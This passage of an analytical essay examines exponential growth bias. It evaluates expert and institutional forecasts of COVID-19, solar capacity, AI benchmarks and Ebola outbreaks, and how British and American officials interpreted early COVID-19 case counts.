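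A method that has people double a number repeatedly will also mislead them when growth slows. Starting from 50,000 infections, five more doublings, one every three days, give 1.6 million on 9 April, but the United States had confirmed fewer than 500,000 by then. Adding 25,000 every three days gives 175,000, which is also wrong but closer. Forecasters therefore need to tell the public what will happen if growth continues at its present rate and why it might not.

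Melnik-Leroy and colleagues tested a two-slide lesson. Students with the logarithmic graph learned how its axis works, and those with the linear graph learned to compare the size and timing of the outbreaks. The science students improved far more than the humanities students, so the people who most need such a lesson may benefit least from it. On the logarithmic graph, the share who correctly answered the question about Spain's cases on day 6 rose from 35% to 89% among science students, but only from 50% to 58% among humanities students. On the linear graph, where the correct answer was 640, the science students' average forecast rose from 414 to 615 and the humanities students' from 282 to 406.

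Giving people numbers instead of a line graph has the most consistent support, with similar results from three research groups over more than forty years. Having people work through the doublings one at a time has the next strongest support. Doubling times clearly worked better than growth rates in Schonger and Sele's experiment, but stating the doubling time is not enough. Everyone in Lammers and colleagues' stepwise study knew the doubling time, and those who answered at once still gave much lower forecasts than those who worked through the doublings. Questions about time gained look promising, but the evidence for them comes only from Schonger and Sele's experiment. Logarithmic scales help some readers with some tasks, but are risky for an audience that hasn't learned to read them.

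In early 2022, Berg and colleagues searched for studies of exponential growth bias in infectious disease. They found about a dozen, with methods and outcomes too different to combine statistically, so a conclusive pooled estimate is unlikely soon.

There is also little evidence that any of these benefits last. Lammers and colleagues measured the effect of their instructions in the same session, as did Jäckle and Ettensperger. Melnik-Leroy and colleagues' students answered the same questions about the same data immediately after the lesson, so some of them may have learned only how to read that one graph. Nikolov and colleagues' weekly surveys were part of a field experiment that randomly assigned information to participants. That experiment could have shown whether an effect lasts for several weeks, but their paper does not include its results.

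## How institutional and expert forecasts of fast growth turned out

Governments and agencies can get forecasts from specialists, who have models and time to use them, and anyone can later compare those forecasts with what happened. If institutions shared the bias that psychologists found in students in the laboratory, their forecasts of fast growth would mostly be too low. Some were too low, by a factor of up to ten, but others were too high, in one famous case by a factor of about thirty.

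### Infectious-disease experts in early 2020

For 13 consecutive weeks from mid-February to May 2020, McAndrew and Reich surveyed infectious disease modelers for *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic* (2022). Each week, 15 to 22 experts gave ranges or probabilities, which McAndrew and Reich averaged with equal weights into a single forecast.

At the start of each week, the experts predicted the number of confirmed US cases by Sunday. In the first four surveys, the middle of the pooled forecast was on average 51% too low. For comparison, if a total doubles every three days, a six-day forecast that assumes the same increase as in the previous six days will be 56% too low. The typical expert also scored worse in the first five surveys than an imaginary "unskilled forecaster" who spread probability evenly between the lowest and highest values anyone had proposed.

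Misjudged growth may not fully explain why the forecasts were too low. Perkins and colleagues estimated that testing was expanding in early March, so even an expert who projected the epidemic perfectly could have forecast too few confirmed cases.

From the fifth survey onwards, the average error was only 2.5%. McAndrew and Reich had started giving the experts weekly feedback on 9 March, which may have helped. But growth also slowed during the spring, which made forecasting easier, and large errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an average.

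The experts' longer-range forecasts look less like linear extrapolation. In mid-March, when fewer than 100 Americans had died of COVID-19, the pooled forecast gave a 66% probability to more than 100,000 deaths by the end of the year. Projecting the latest daily deaths forward at a constant rate would not have produced a thousandfold increase. The central forecasts in five surveys ranged from 150,000 to just over 250,000, all below the reported total of 336,802. A computational model that the federal government used in late March did worse, predicting 81,000 deaths and an end to the outbreak by early August.

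The actual number of deaths fell within the experts' range every time. However, the range from 16 March started at 6,000, so it would not have helped in deciding how many hospital beds to prepare.

The experts' largest error was in estimating how many Americans had already caught the virus. McAndrew and Reich compared these estimates with four reconstructions from 2021. For early March, the estimates were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than most of the reconstructions, which are themselves very uncertain. Models published at the time also underestimated infections. If infections double every three days, a hundredfold undercount puts a forecast 20 days behind, even with the correct growth rate.

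In April 2020, Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter asked experts and members of the public how many people in the UK would die of COVID-19 by the end of the year, and reported the results in *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* (2021). The official total was 75,346. According to CIDRAP's *Experts' COVID predictions imperfect but better than public's*, the median forecast was 30,000 among the experts and 25,000 among the public. The experts were also overconfident, though less so than the public. The ranges they were 75% sure of contained the actual outcome only 44% of the time, compared with 12% for the public.

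This result is weak evidence of how well people understand compounding. The UK had been in lockdown for two weeks or more when people answered, and the year-end total depended heavily on whether a second wave would come in the autumn. Someone who understood doubling perfectly could still have guessed that wrong. The University of Cambridge also cautions against treating experts' forecasts as a test of epidemiological models, many of which were reasonably accurate over short periods but less so further ahead.

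### Solar power and AI

Solar power is a cleaner test because its capacity kept compounding for decades. In its 2010 *World Energy Outlook*, the International Energy Agency projected that the world would have about 180 gigawatts of solar capacity in 2024. The world passed that figure in early 2015 and had about 1,900 gigawatts by the end of 2024.

Extending a straight line would have produced a similar forecast. At the end of 2009, the world had about 23 gigawatts of solar capacity, including about 7 added that year. Adding 7 gigawatts a year through 2024 would have brought the total to roughly 130, but capacity doubled about every 2.4 years.

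Later editions repeated the error. Auke Hoekstra, a Dutch energy researcher, plotted the agency's successive projections of annual additions to world solar capacity. Each edition started from a higher level than the last but projected roughly flat additions from there. Someone who extrapolated linearly and kept updating with new data would make the same error.

The agency says its scenarios describe what would follow from particular policies and are not predictions. That is a fair defence of any single edition, since governments did adopt more generous policies than the scenarios assumed, but it is less convincing for a decade of misses in the same direction. Even with fixed policies, an analyst has to estimate how fast panels will get cheaper, and they got cheaper partly because manufacturers were making so many of them.

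Forecasters also underestimated AI progress. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for specialists and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record on earlier questions, and it scored the short-range forecasts in 2025. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the AI specialists had given 8.6%. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached it in July 2025. Across four questions about AI test scores, the superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and the specialists had given 24.6%.

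These people clearly expected slower progress, but their error may not have been exponential growth bias, because test scores are capped at 100% and don't grow in proportion to their current level. Revenue can grow that way. In an AI Digest survey of forecasts for 2025, the forecasts of test scores were fairly close overall, but the combined annualised revenue of three leading AI companies was nearly twice the median forecast. The larger miss was on the quantity that compounds, though one year of one industry's sales is thin evidence.

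### The 1.4 million Ebola cases that did not happen

In September 2014, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic*, in which Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues calculated that Liberia and Sierra Leone would have about 550,000 cases by 20 January 2015 if nothing changed. They thought health workers were recording only one case in 2.5, so they multiplied by 2.5 to get 1.4 million, the figure that made headlines.

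By that date, the World Health Organization (WHO) had counted about 19,000 cases in the two countries. The forecast of 550,000 reported cases was about 29 times that count. Critics who use the 1.4 million instead get a ratio of more than 70, but that figure is an estimate of all cases, including unreported ones.

The projection extended the growth of late August, when cases were doubling every 15 to 20 days in Liberia and every 30 to 40 days in Sierra Leone. For 30 September, about a month ahead, it gave 8,000 reported cases, and the two countries had about 6,300. A forecast that was 1.3 times too high after one month was 29 times too high after less than five. If a forecaster assumes a growth rate of g and the true average rate is r, the ratio of forecast to outcome after t days is

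e^((g − r)t)

so the error compounds just as the cases do, and someone who compounds a rate that later falls will be far too high.

Meltzer and colleagues projected 1.4 million Ebola cases if there were no further intervention or changes in behaviour. The same paper projected that the epidemic would be nearly over by January if about 70% of patients were in treatment units or in other settings where they were unlikely to infect anyone. Governments then sent money, staff and soldiers, and people in the affected countries changed how they cared for the sick and buried the dead.

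A conditional projection has the form "if C, then X". If C turns out to be false, the absence of X is no evidence against the projection. The projection may even make C false, as when a forecast of disaster persuades a government to prevent it, which a public health agency would count as a success.

However, this reasoning can be used to excuse any failed warning, so it matters what stopped the growth. In Liberia, new cases were already falling by the time most of the foreign treatment units opened. *The New York Times* reported in 2015 that the 11 units built by the American military had treated only 28 Ebola patients in total, so they cannot have done much to end the epidemic there. Changes in behaviour and safer burials probably did more, and people who saw their neighbours die had reason to change their behaviour without a warning from the CDC. The projection was correct for a population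 that went on behaving as before, but that was never very likely to happen.

A fairer way to score conditional forecasts is to collect one for each possible condition and check only the one whose condition occurred. McAndrew and Reich did this in the spring of 2020, when they asked experts to predict the average number of daily COVID-19 cases in Texas about six weeks later. The experts expected 1,358 if the state kept loosening its restrictions and 825 if it did not. Texas reopened its shops, and the first forecast was 23% too low. The second would have been 54% too low, but it does not count as an error because its condition was not met.

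Scoring this way still requires judging which condition applied. For Georgia, the experts expected 1,044 cases a day if restrictions loosened and 487 if they did not, and the actual number was about 600. McAndrew and Reich score the second forecast, which had an error of 18%, because the state had extended its stay-at-home order for people at high risk. One could equally say that Georgia had loosened its restrictions for everyone else, which would make the relevant error 75%.

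### The 2026 Ebola outbreak

On 5 June 2026, the CDC published scenarios for another outbreak, which the Democratic Republic of the Congo had declared three weeks earlier. The cause is Bundibugyo virus, which is related to the better-known Ebola virus and had no approved vaccine or treatment. In *Modeled Scenario Projections for the Ebola Disease Outbreak Caused by Bundibugyo Virus*, Mooring, Koval and colleagues (2026) simulated chains of infection that each began with one person. They kept 500 that matched an assumed number of deaths by 24 May and continued them to 22 August with different shares of patients in isolation.

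The main version of the model assumed 50 deaths by 24 May. With 20% of patients isolated, 65% of simulations reached at least 20,000 cases and 15% stayed below 10,000. With 70% isolated, 94% stayed below 10,000.

ESCMID's *Day-100 update Bundibugyo virus disease outbreak* (2026) reported 5,514 confirmed cases and 2,642 deaths in the country by 22 August. The most likely range of the projection for poor isolation therefore looks at least 3.6 times too high, though this comparison is fair only if isolation was in fact poor. At the briefing recorded in CDC's *Update on Ebola Outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo* (2026), one official thought that isolation was at the lower end of the range they had modelled, and another stressed that a scenario "is not a forecast".

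Later evidence points the same way but is not conclusive. Kabasele, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Characteristics and Monitoring of the 2026 Outbreak of Ebola Disease*, found that 59% of confirmed deaths in the three weeks to 21 August happened outside treatment units. They had no current figure for isolation but quoted one of 15% to 20% from 12 July. The text applies that figure to new patients whom health workers already knew as contacts, while a note to the table applies it to patients isolated within 24 hours.

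The number of deaths also makes it unlikely that the response achieved the 70% isolation that the case count alone might suggest. In 90% of the simulations with that much isolation, fewer than 2,000 people died.

How accurate the simulations were depends even more on the number of unconfirmed cases. *Ebola Outbreak May Be Three Times The Official Size* (Cullinan, 2026) reported in August that the true total might be three times the official one. That would mean about 16,500 cases on 22 August, which is still below the most likely range for poor isolation but much closer to it than the official count. In June, one research group had estimated between 3.0 and 10.2 infections for every reported case. If the upper figure still applied in August, there were more than 50,000 infections, and the outbreak was larger than in most of the simulations.

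Critics gave reasons to expect an overestimate well before the result was known. On 17 June, the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control (ECDC) reviewed the evidence in its *Overview of available modelling evidence to inform the scale and potential spread* (2026). The ECDC noted that the CDC model used a median reproduction number of 2.51, while an estimate from an earlier outbreak of the same virus in the country was 1.37. The model also left out the precautions people take when they see others fall ill.

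Over three months, projected growth depends heavily on the choice of reproduction number. If 20% of patients infect nobody, 2.51 falls to about 2.0 and 1.37 to about 1.1. With 15 days between one infection and the next, 90 days allows six generations. New infections per generation would grow 64-fold at 2.0 but would not double at 1.1. Mooring and colleagues acknowledge that the true value could be higher or lower than they assumed, and attribute the high risk mainly to the outbreak's size when health officials first confirmed it.

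The official counts can also be used to test linear and exponential extrapolation. There were 378 confirmed cases on 2 June, including 15 in Uganda, and 782 on 13 June. WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) gives 8,728 for the Democratic Republic of the Congo by 6 October, and WHO's count was 12,550 by 2 December. The table shows the predictions of two naive methods, one that repeats the latest average daily increase and one that repeats the latest growth rate.

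| Counts used | Date forecast | Straight line | Constant growth rate | Confirmed cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 June and 13 June | 22 August | 3,400 | 80,000 | 5,514 |
| 22 August and 6 October | 2 December | 12,800 | 15,600 | 12,550 |

In June, the straight-line forecast was 39% too low and the exponential forecast was more than 14 times too high. Laboratories were expanding their capacity, so the early doubling was partly due to increased testing. In the autumn, the straight-line forecast was almost exactly right. A person with severe exponential growth bias would have made more accurate forecasts than someone who had learned about exponential growth and applied it mechanically.

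By then the outbreak was no longer growing exponentially. In September, allAfrica's *Ebola Outbreak Slows in Parts of DR Congo but Crisis Remains Severe* (2026) reported that daily cases had fallen from about 120 to nearly 80. The Congolese health minister said the epidemic had passed its peak, but WHO thought it was too early to say so. Confirmed cases have since supported the minister's claim, though they have fallen only a little further, averaging 67 a day between early October and early December.

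It is not clear why cases levelled off, but it was not for lack of people to infect. ABC News' *Experts warn of wider spread as Ebola outbreak reaches plateau* (2026) put the plateau at 400 to 500 new cases a week and reported that fewer than a quarter of them were in people health workers already knew were contacts. A shortage of tests may have kept the count steady. In August, Kabasele and colleagues found that laboratories were testing only 72% of the alerts that investigators had judged valid.

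In late October, ABC News reported that the current outbreak had at least three times as many cases as the West African epidemic had at the same time after its declaration. Five weeks later, Xinhua's *Ebola outbreak tops 12,500 cases as response sees mixed progress* (2026) cited a figure of 1.5 times as many from the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention. The two comparisons may not start from the same date, but the ratio would be expected to fall because the West African epidemic was still accelerating at that stage. That epidemic eventually exceeded 28,000 cases. In October, experts disagreed about whether the current outbreak would pass that total, and researchers were preparing new projections.

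### What separates the misses, and which ones people remember

Each ratio in the table is the forecast divided by the outcome, so a ratio below 1 means the forecast was too low. For the 2026 Ebola scenario, the ratio uses the bottom of the most likely range.

| Forecast | Made in | Method | Forecast ÷ outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| US COVID-19 cases, less than a week ahead | February and March 2020 | Expert judgement | 0.49 |
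| US COVID-19 deaths by the end of 2020 | March to May 2020 | Expert judgement | 0.45 to 0.75 |
| UK COVID-19 deaths by the end of 2020 | April 2020 | Expert judgement | 0.40 |
| World solar capacity in 2024 | 2010 | Policy scenario | 0.1 |
| Ebola in Liberia and Sierra Leone | September 2014 | Model with no change in behaviour | 29 |
| Ebola with 20% isolation | June 2026 | Model with fixed isolation | At least 3.6 |

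The low forecasts came mostly from people using judgement, and the high ones from models that compounded a rate for months. The American government's model of March 2020 was also much too low, so computation alone doesn't explain the difference. Both Ebola models assumed that people would do nothing new to protect themselves.

Whether growth continues also depends on whether people want to stop it. Buyers wanted solar panels, and each doubling made the next one cheaper, whereas people in an Ebola outbreak have strong reasons to stop the spread. A constant growth rate was therefore a much better assumption for solar power than for Ebola, at least over several doublings. COVID-19 fell in between, because people cut their contacts and then resumed them.

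The purpose of a forecast may also matter. The CDC official leading the 2026 response said the reports were partly meant to help gather resources. An agency trying to do that has more reason to worry about a projection that is too low than one that is too high, although the CDC published its favourable scenarios alongside the alarming ones.

These forecasts are not a random sample, so they don't show how often institutions underestimate growth. Several are well known because they were so wrong. Historians and journalists also tend to study threats that became large, which makes even unbiased forecasters look complacent.

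Suppose that 100 new outbreaks look identical at first, but ten will grow to 10,000 cases and 90 will stop at 100. The average is 1,090 cases, so a good forecaster predicts that number for each outbreak. Her forecast is too low by a factor of about nine for the ten that grow and too high by a factor of about 11 for the other 90, which get little attention. A reader who knows only about the ten would wrongly conclude that she has exponential growth bias.

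Surveys with questions fixed in advance reduce this problem but do not remove it. The weekly COVID-19 forecasts and the AI tournament are therefore better evidence than the solar or 2014 Ebola projections, but McAndrew and Reich started their surveys because a dangerous virus was already spreading, and the AI questions covered a field that happened to advance very quickly. A proper test would score forecasts for every outbreak that health agencies assessed over many years, including those that ended after a dozen cases.

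## How governments read the first COVID-19 case counts

British officials and scientists left an unusually full record of how they read the first COVID-19 counts. The government published its scientific advisers' minutes in 2020, and a public inquiry later questioned many of the people who had written or read them. The American record is less complete, partly because the White House coronavirus task force did not publish minutes. Both governments acted late, and people in both countries misjudged the epidemic's growth, though rarely by assuming it was linear.

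### What British advisers knew by early March

The Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), which advises the British government in a crisis, doubted the official counts from its first meeting on the virus, on 22 January. Members heard that Wuhan could not keep up with testing and concluded that there were almost certainly many more cases than China had reported, according to *Precautionary SAGE meeting on Wuhan Coronavirus (WN-CoV)* (2020). *SAGE 4 minutes* (2020) records that by 4 February they thought China might be detecting one case in 15 and other countries one in four.

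On 3 February, when the UK had two confirmed cases, SAGE's modelling subgroup, SPI-M-O (2020), also estimated that the epidemic in Hubei, the province around Wuhan, was doubling every three to five days. Two cases that doubled every four days would have become about 9,700 by 23 March, when the UK went into lockdown with 6,650 confirmed cases. The two totals are close partly by luck, because travellers kept bringing the virus in and tests missed most infections. But anyone who applied this doubling time to the UK's cases in early February would have had good reason to worry about March.

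A week later, when the UK had eight confirmed cases, the modellers saw "a realistic probability" that the virus was already spreading steadily there or soon would be (SPI-M-O, *Consensus Statement on 2019 Novel Coronavirus (2019-nCoV)*, 2020). On 17 February, SPI-M-O (2020) added that the virus would infect around 80% of the British population if it spread as it had in Wuhan.

On 6 February, Prime Minister Boris Johnson's chief adviser, Dominic Cummings, told colleagues that Vallance thought the virus was probably out of control and would sweep the world. A day earlier, ministers had heard at an emergency meeting that China might still contain it. *Sixth SAGE meeting on Wuhan Coronavirus (Covid-19)* (2020) records that on 11 February SAGE agreed the government should keep using its plans for pandemic influenza, which were mainly about coping with a disease that nobody expected to be able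 to stop.

Heather Hallett, who chairs the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, called February 2020 "a lost month" in her statement on the Inquiry's *Module 2 report core decision making and political governance*, published in November 2025. She found that all four UK governments knew the worst case but failed to appreciate the urgency.

The advisers may have contributed to this by talking mostly about when the epidemic would peak. *SAGE 14 minutes* (2020) records that on 10 March SAGE thought the peak was 10 to 14 weeks away if the government did nothing, which meant between mid-May and mid-June. But hospitals would run out of beds long before then. *SAGE 17 minutes* (2020) records an estimate, made eight days later, that London's intensive care units could be full by early April. A minister who planned around the peak would have thought there were months left when there were about three weeks.

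### A doubling time that grew longer before it shrank

The table sets the advisers' doubling times beside the number of cases the government had confirmed.

| Date in 2020 | Confirmed UK cases | Doubling time in use | What it described |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 February | 2 | 3 to 5 days | Hubei |
| 17 February | 9 | 3 to 5 days | Hubei, early in its outbreak |
| 2 March | 40 | 4 to 6 days | Wuhan |
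| 16 March | 1,543 | 5 to 6 days | UK cases |
| 18 March | 1,950 (17 March) | 5 to 7 days | UK cases before any restrictions |
| 20 March | 3,983 | 3 to 5 days | UK intensive care cases |
| 23 March | 6,650 | 3 to 4 days | UK intensive care patients |
| 25 March | 9,529 | 3.3 days | Worst case for planning |

Pellis and colleagues later estimated a doubling time of three days for Europe, which was closer to the February range than to the one SAGE was using in mid-March. The UK's confirmed cases had also been growing at about that rate, doubling every 2.5 days from 2 to 10 March, every 2.9 days over the next six days, and every 3.3 days in the week before lockdown.

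SAGE had reason to distrust those counts because testing was changing. On 13 March, the UK stopped testing most people outside hospitals, which should have slowed the rise in counted cases, but it expanded hospital testing at the same time. SPI-M-O's modellers had also warned in their *Consensus Statement on 2019 Novel Coronavirus (Covid-19)* (2020) that accurate British estimates would take weeks once the virus was widespread, and in the meantime they relied on data from China.

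SAGE's members clearly understood compounding. Like many laboratory subjects, they used too small an exponent, but they took theirs from data on a different country. The error still made a large difference. On 10 March, SAGE thought the UK might have as many as 10,000 cases. By 23 March, that number would grow to about 61,000 if cases doubled every five days and about 202,000 if they doubled every three.

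The wrong doubling time also made it harder to correct for late data. On 13 March, SAGE realised that its modellers' data were five to seven days old and that the UK had more cases than the group had thought, according to *SAGE 15 minutes* (2020). Over such a lag, cases grow by a factor of 2 to 2.6 if they double every five days, and by a factor of 3.2 to 5 if they double every three. SAGE nevertheless concluded that the UK was on broadly the same trajectory as before.

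SAGE's estimate of the epidemic's size then rose sharply. On 10 March, SAGE put the total at 5,000 to 10,000 cases. On 16 March, it thought there might be 5,000 to 10,000 new cases every day, although *Sixteenth SAGE meeting on Wuhan Coronavirus (Covid-19)* (2020) stresses the great uncertainty. If infections double every five days, about 13% of all infections so far happened in the last day, so the new estimate implied a total of roughly 39,000 to 77,000. At that rate, the earlier estimate would have grown to only 11,500 to 23,000 by 16 March. If both estimates covered everyone infected so far, most of the increase therefore came from correcting the earlier estimate rather than from new infections.

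The planned triggers for action also depended on the doubling time. On 10 March, SAGE suggested that people with symptoms isolate at home once the UK had had about 100 intensive care cases. Whole households would isolate, and older people would reduce their contacts, between 100 and 300 cases. SAGE expected this second step one to three weeks after the first. But if cases double every three days, they rise from 100 to 300 in less than five days.

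Patients also reach intensive care some time after infection. SPI-M-O's *Consensus view on Covid-19* (2020) estimated on 20 March that any new measure would take two to three weeks to affect admissions. Suppose a government acts when intensive care cases reach 100. If cases double every five days, the total will reach 700 to 1,800 before the measure can affect admissions, or 2,500 to 12,800 if they double every three days. England had about 4,000 adult critical care beds, and other patients already occupied most of them.

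The government acted before the triggers were met. On 12 March it advised people with symptoms to isolate, and on 16 March, when the UK still had fewer than 100 intensive care cases, it extended that advice to their whole households.

On 25 March 2020, two days into the UK's lockdown, the modellers on SPI-M-O agreed that the doubling time was the most important epidemiological factor in how bad a partly controlled epidemic would be (*Consensus view on Covid-19*, 2020).

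### The dispute over what SAGE knew on 16 March

Vallance told the Inquiry that SAGE learned over the weekend of 14 and 15 March that the epidemic was larger and growing faster than anyone had expected, and changed its advice as a result. James Annan, a climate scientist, disputed this in a letter to the Inquiry, which he published on the blog julesandjames (2023). He pointed out that SAGE was still using a doubling time of five to six days on 16 March and five to seven on 18 March, and did not adopt three to four days until 23 March. He suggested that Vallance had confused two weekends.

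The minutes support Annan on the doubling time and support Vallance on the size of the epidemic, because SAGE had recognised by 13 March that there were more cases than it had thought. Annan goes too far when he argues that there is no evidence that SAGE called for urgent action from 16 March. That day, SAGE advised the government to introduce additional social distancing as soon as possible and noted that its advice on how quickly to act had changed. It did not ask for a compulsory lockdown, though, and on 18 March it still thought the existing measures should have a significant effect if people complied.

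The exact wording is also uncertain, because the 13 March minutes survive in more than one version. *Fifteenth SAGE meeting on Wuhan Coronavirus (Covid-19)* (2020) states that the UK was further ahead on the epidemic curve than SAGE had thought, while the version on the government's website says only that it "may" have been. One version recommends isolating households "as soon as practical", and the other "soon". Cases were doubling every three days, so this difference in timing could have mattered to ministers.

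On 10 March, the advisers thought the UK was four to five weeks behind Italy. By 18 March, they thought it was two to four weeks behind. An epidemic that doubles every three days grows 25-fold in two weeks, so a small change in the estimated lag implies a large change in the number of infections.

### Fifteen cases in the United States

On 25 February, Nancy Messonnier, who led the CDC's work on respiratory diseases, told reporters that the virus would spread in American communities and that the only question was when. The next day, President Trump said that the country had 15 cases and that the number would soon be close to zero. His count excluded about 45 cases among people the government had flown home from Wuhan or the *Diamond Princess* cruise ship.

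If those 15 people had been the only ones infected, he could have been right. Health workers knew who they were, and most were recovering. But he treated the confirmed cases as all the cases. This error differs from linear extrapolation, which would have predicted a slow rise. On the same day, the CDC reported a California patient whose infection had no known link to travel or to another case.

The count was low partly because the United States was testing hardly anyone. The CDC had sent a test to state laboratories in early February, but many could not get it to work. In 2023, the inspector general of the US health department blamed weak internal controls at the CDC. Federal rules made it difficult for other laboratories to use their own tests until 29 February. In late February, the CDC was still reporting fewer than 500 people tested, not counting those the government had flown home.

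The testing rules also made it hard to detect local spread, which mattered most. For most of February, the CDC advised doctors to test mainly people who had been to China or had contact with a known patient. Someone who caught the virus from a stranger in Seattle was unlikely to qualify. An official who saw that nearly all confirmed cases were linked to travel might have concluded that the virus was not spreading locally, when doctors had barely looked for local spread. These rules help explain why Perkins and colleagues' estimate of the share of infections detected in late February is so low.

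Trump's tweet of 9 March comes closer to exponential growth bias. He wrote that 37,000 Americans had died of flu the previous year without anything shutting down, and that the new virus had so far caused 546 confirmed cases and 22 deaths. Going from 22 deaths to 37,000 takes fewer than 11 doublings, or about 32 days if deaths double every three days. The United States passed 37,000 reported COVID-19 deaths around 18 April, 40 days after the tweet.

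However, Trump may not have believed what he was telling the public. On 7 February, he told the journalist Bob Woodward that the virus was deadlier than even severe flu, and on 19 March he told him that he liked to play it down to avoid a panic. He may still have misjudged how fast the virus would spread, since he could have known it was deadly without knowing that. His public statements don't establish whether he did, because he had admitted that they were meant to reassure.

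On 16 March, the White House asked Americans to avoid gatherings of more than ten people for 15 days. By then the country had confirmed more than 4,000 cases.

### What one week might have saved

Hallett reports modelling in which a UK lockdown one week earlier, on about 16 March, would have reduced deaths in England up to 1 July by 48%, or about 23,000. Pei, Kandula and Shaman (2020), in *Differential effects of intervention timing on COVID-19 spread in the United States*, fitted a model to reported cases and deaths and to movement between American counties, then reran it with each county's fall in transmission starting earlier. In the version they released in May 2020, they estimated that starting one week earlier would have prevented about 36,000 of the 65,000 deaths reported by 3 May, or 55%, and that starting two weeks earlier would have prevented about 54,000, or 83%.

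These reductions are smaller than simple doubling would suggest. If infections double every three days, acting a week earlier reduces them by 80%. A reduction of 48% corresponds to infections doubling about every seven days. The most likely reason is that many people had already changed their behaviour in the week before the British lockdown. On 23 March, SAGE heard that the number of people passing through London's transport hubs had fallen by 80% to 90% over the weekend, according to *SAGE 18 minutes* (2020). An earlier lockdown would therefore have replaced a week in which growth was already slowing.

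By the same logic, introducing the voluntary measures earlier might have had a greater benefit for each day gained. Hallett thinks that if the government had introduced its 16 March restrictions sooner, the lockdown might have been shorter or even unnecessary. She does not quantify this effect.

The British estimate has drawn strong criticism. Johnston (2026), in *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*, reports that Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson, two prominent critics of lockdowns, accuse the Inquiry of presenting speculative modelling as settled fact. The figure came from the Imperial College London team of Neil Ferguson, a member of SAGE and one of the best-known advocates of stricter measures, so it would be reasonable to ask for an independent team to repeat the work.

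A more specific objection is that modellers may credit lockdowns with the effects of changes people were already making. The statistician Simon Wood argued in 2021 that, judging by the dates of later deaths, infections in the UK were probably already falling before 23 March. If he is right, an earlier lockdown would still have prevented some infections around the peak, but probably fewer than estimated by a model in which the lockdown caused most of the decline.

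Both estimates also assume that people would have complied just as well a week earlier. In the American simulation, the change begins around 8 March, when the country had reported about 20 deaths. Many people stayed at home in late March because they had seen pictures from Italian and New York hospitals, and they might have ignored an earlier request to stay at home. Pei and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions are idealised and that public awareness might have lagged.

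Not every death avoided by 1 July in a model is avoided for good. A country with fewer infections in spring has less immunity in autumn, when some of the people it protected could catch the virus. But people infected later had a better chance of surviving, because doctors learned from a British trial in June 2020 that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, reduced deaths among the sickest patients, and vaccination began in December.

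Finally, the estimates cover only deaths from COVID-19, not the harm that an extra week of lockdown would have done to schooling, livelihoods and other medical care. So they can't show by themselves that an earlier lockdown would have been the right decision, though a week is short compared with how long the restrictions lasted.

It is much more certain that locking down a week earlier would have saved lives in England than how many it would have saved. Infections were still growing in mid-March, and each day of growth meant more people in hospital weeks later. The number saved could have been 23,000 or half that, depending on details of behaviour that nobody measured well at the time.

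### New Zealand at 102 cases

On 23 March, Johnson and New Zealand's prime minister, Jacinda Ardern, both announced lockdowns. The UK had 6,650 confirmed cases and 335 deaths, while New Zealand had 102 cases and no deaths. Ardern reminded New Zealanders that Italy had once had 102 cases too. By early June, New Zealand had no active cases left, after a total of about 1,500 cases and 22 deaths.

Adjusting for population narrows the gap in confirmed cases. New Zealand had about 20 cases per million people and the UK about 99, so by this measure the UK was a little over two doublings, or about a week, ahead. The UK was actually much further ahead, because British testing by then concentrated on hospitals and hundreds of people had already died.

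Ardern told the public that cases would double every five days if the virus took hold, roughly the rate SAGE was assuming, but her government had a different goal from Johnson's. New Zealand had decided to stamp out local transmission, and for that goal 102 cases was already a lot. The British government was trying to slow the epidemic enough for hospitals to cope, so it had a reason to wait until hospitals were closer to their limits.

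New Zealand also had advantages that the UK lacked. It has no land border, and it confirmed its first case on 28 February, four weeks after the UK. Many of its early cases were in travellers, so closing the border on 19 March removed much of the source of infection. But the British government could also learn from Italy, and SAGE was regularly comparing the UK with Italy.

Taiwan acted even earlier. On 31 December 2019, three weeks before they found a case, its health officials began boarding flights from Wuhan to check passengers. They had no local case count to extrapolate from. Taiwan had suffered badly from SARS, a related virus, in 2003, and checking a few flights was a small burden compared with the harm of missing the start of another epidemic. Taiwan ended 2020 with seven COVID-19 deaths in a population of more than 23 million.

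Officials who remembered the 2009 swine flu pandemic had some reason to doubt the next alarming projection. In July of that year, England's chief medical officer published a worst case of 65,000 British deaths, but the pandemic killed 457 people in the UK.

### Why the governments waited

The British documents most strongly support missing data as an explanation. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that limited testing and weak surveillance kept decision-makers from seeing how far the virus had spread. SAGE's minutes show that it was still waiting for firmer estimates of the infection rate on 10 March and wanted near-real-time data on 16 March. Poor data explain less about February, when the modellers already thought that undetected spread in the UK was plausible. That uncertainty could have been a reason to test more people sooner.

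Vallance's testimony is the best evidence that leaders misunderstood growth. He told the Inquiry in 2023 that Johnson struggled with some scientific concepts and needed to hear them repeatedly. He also recalled a European science adviser saying on a call that his country's leader had enormous problems with exponential curves. Everyone on the call laughed, Vallance said, because it was true in every country. *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* (Hallett, 2025) includes his request for permanent staff in government with enough scientific understanding to "absorb the evidence and understand the implications".

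This is suggestive, but it is an adviser's recollection more than three years later, and it doesn't link the confusion to any particular delay. Hallett's finding that governments failed to appreciate the urgency is consistent with exponential growth bias, but also with complacency and bad briefing. She partly blames misleading assurances that the UK was well prepared, which Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry* traces to the health department. A minister who overestimates the response capacity will think there is more time even if he predicts the growth correctly. But extra capacity adds little time when cases keep doubling, so the overestimate would have to be very large to explain weeks of delay.

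The fear that the public would tire of restrictions appears mainly in officials' spoken remarks. It influenced the public case for waiting, but SAGE's written advice gives it little support. On 9 March, Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, warned that people would tire if the government acted too early. On 13 March, SAGE called the evidence for this "not strong", even for quarantine, and found no comparable evidence for social distancing. It advised against using difficulty with compliance as a reason for delay. On 16 March, it agreed to base its advice on what the health service needed rather than on the limited evidence about compliance.

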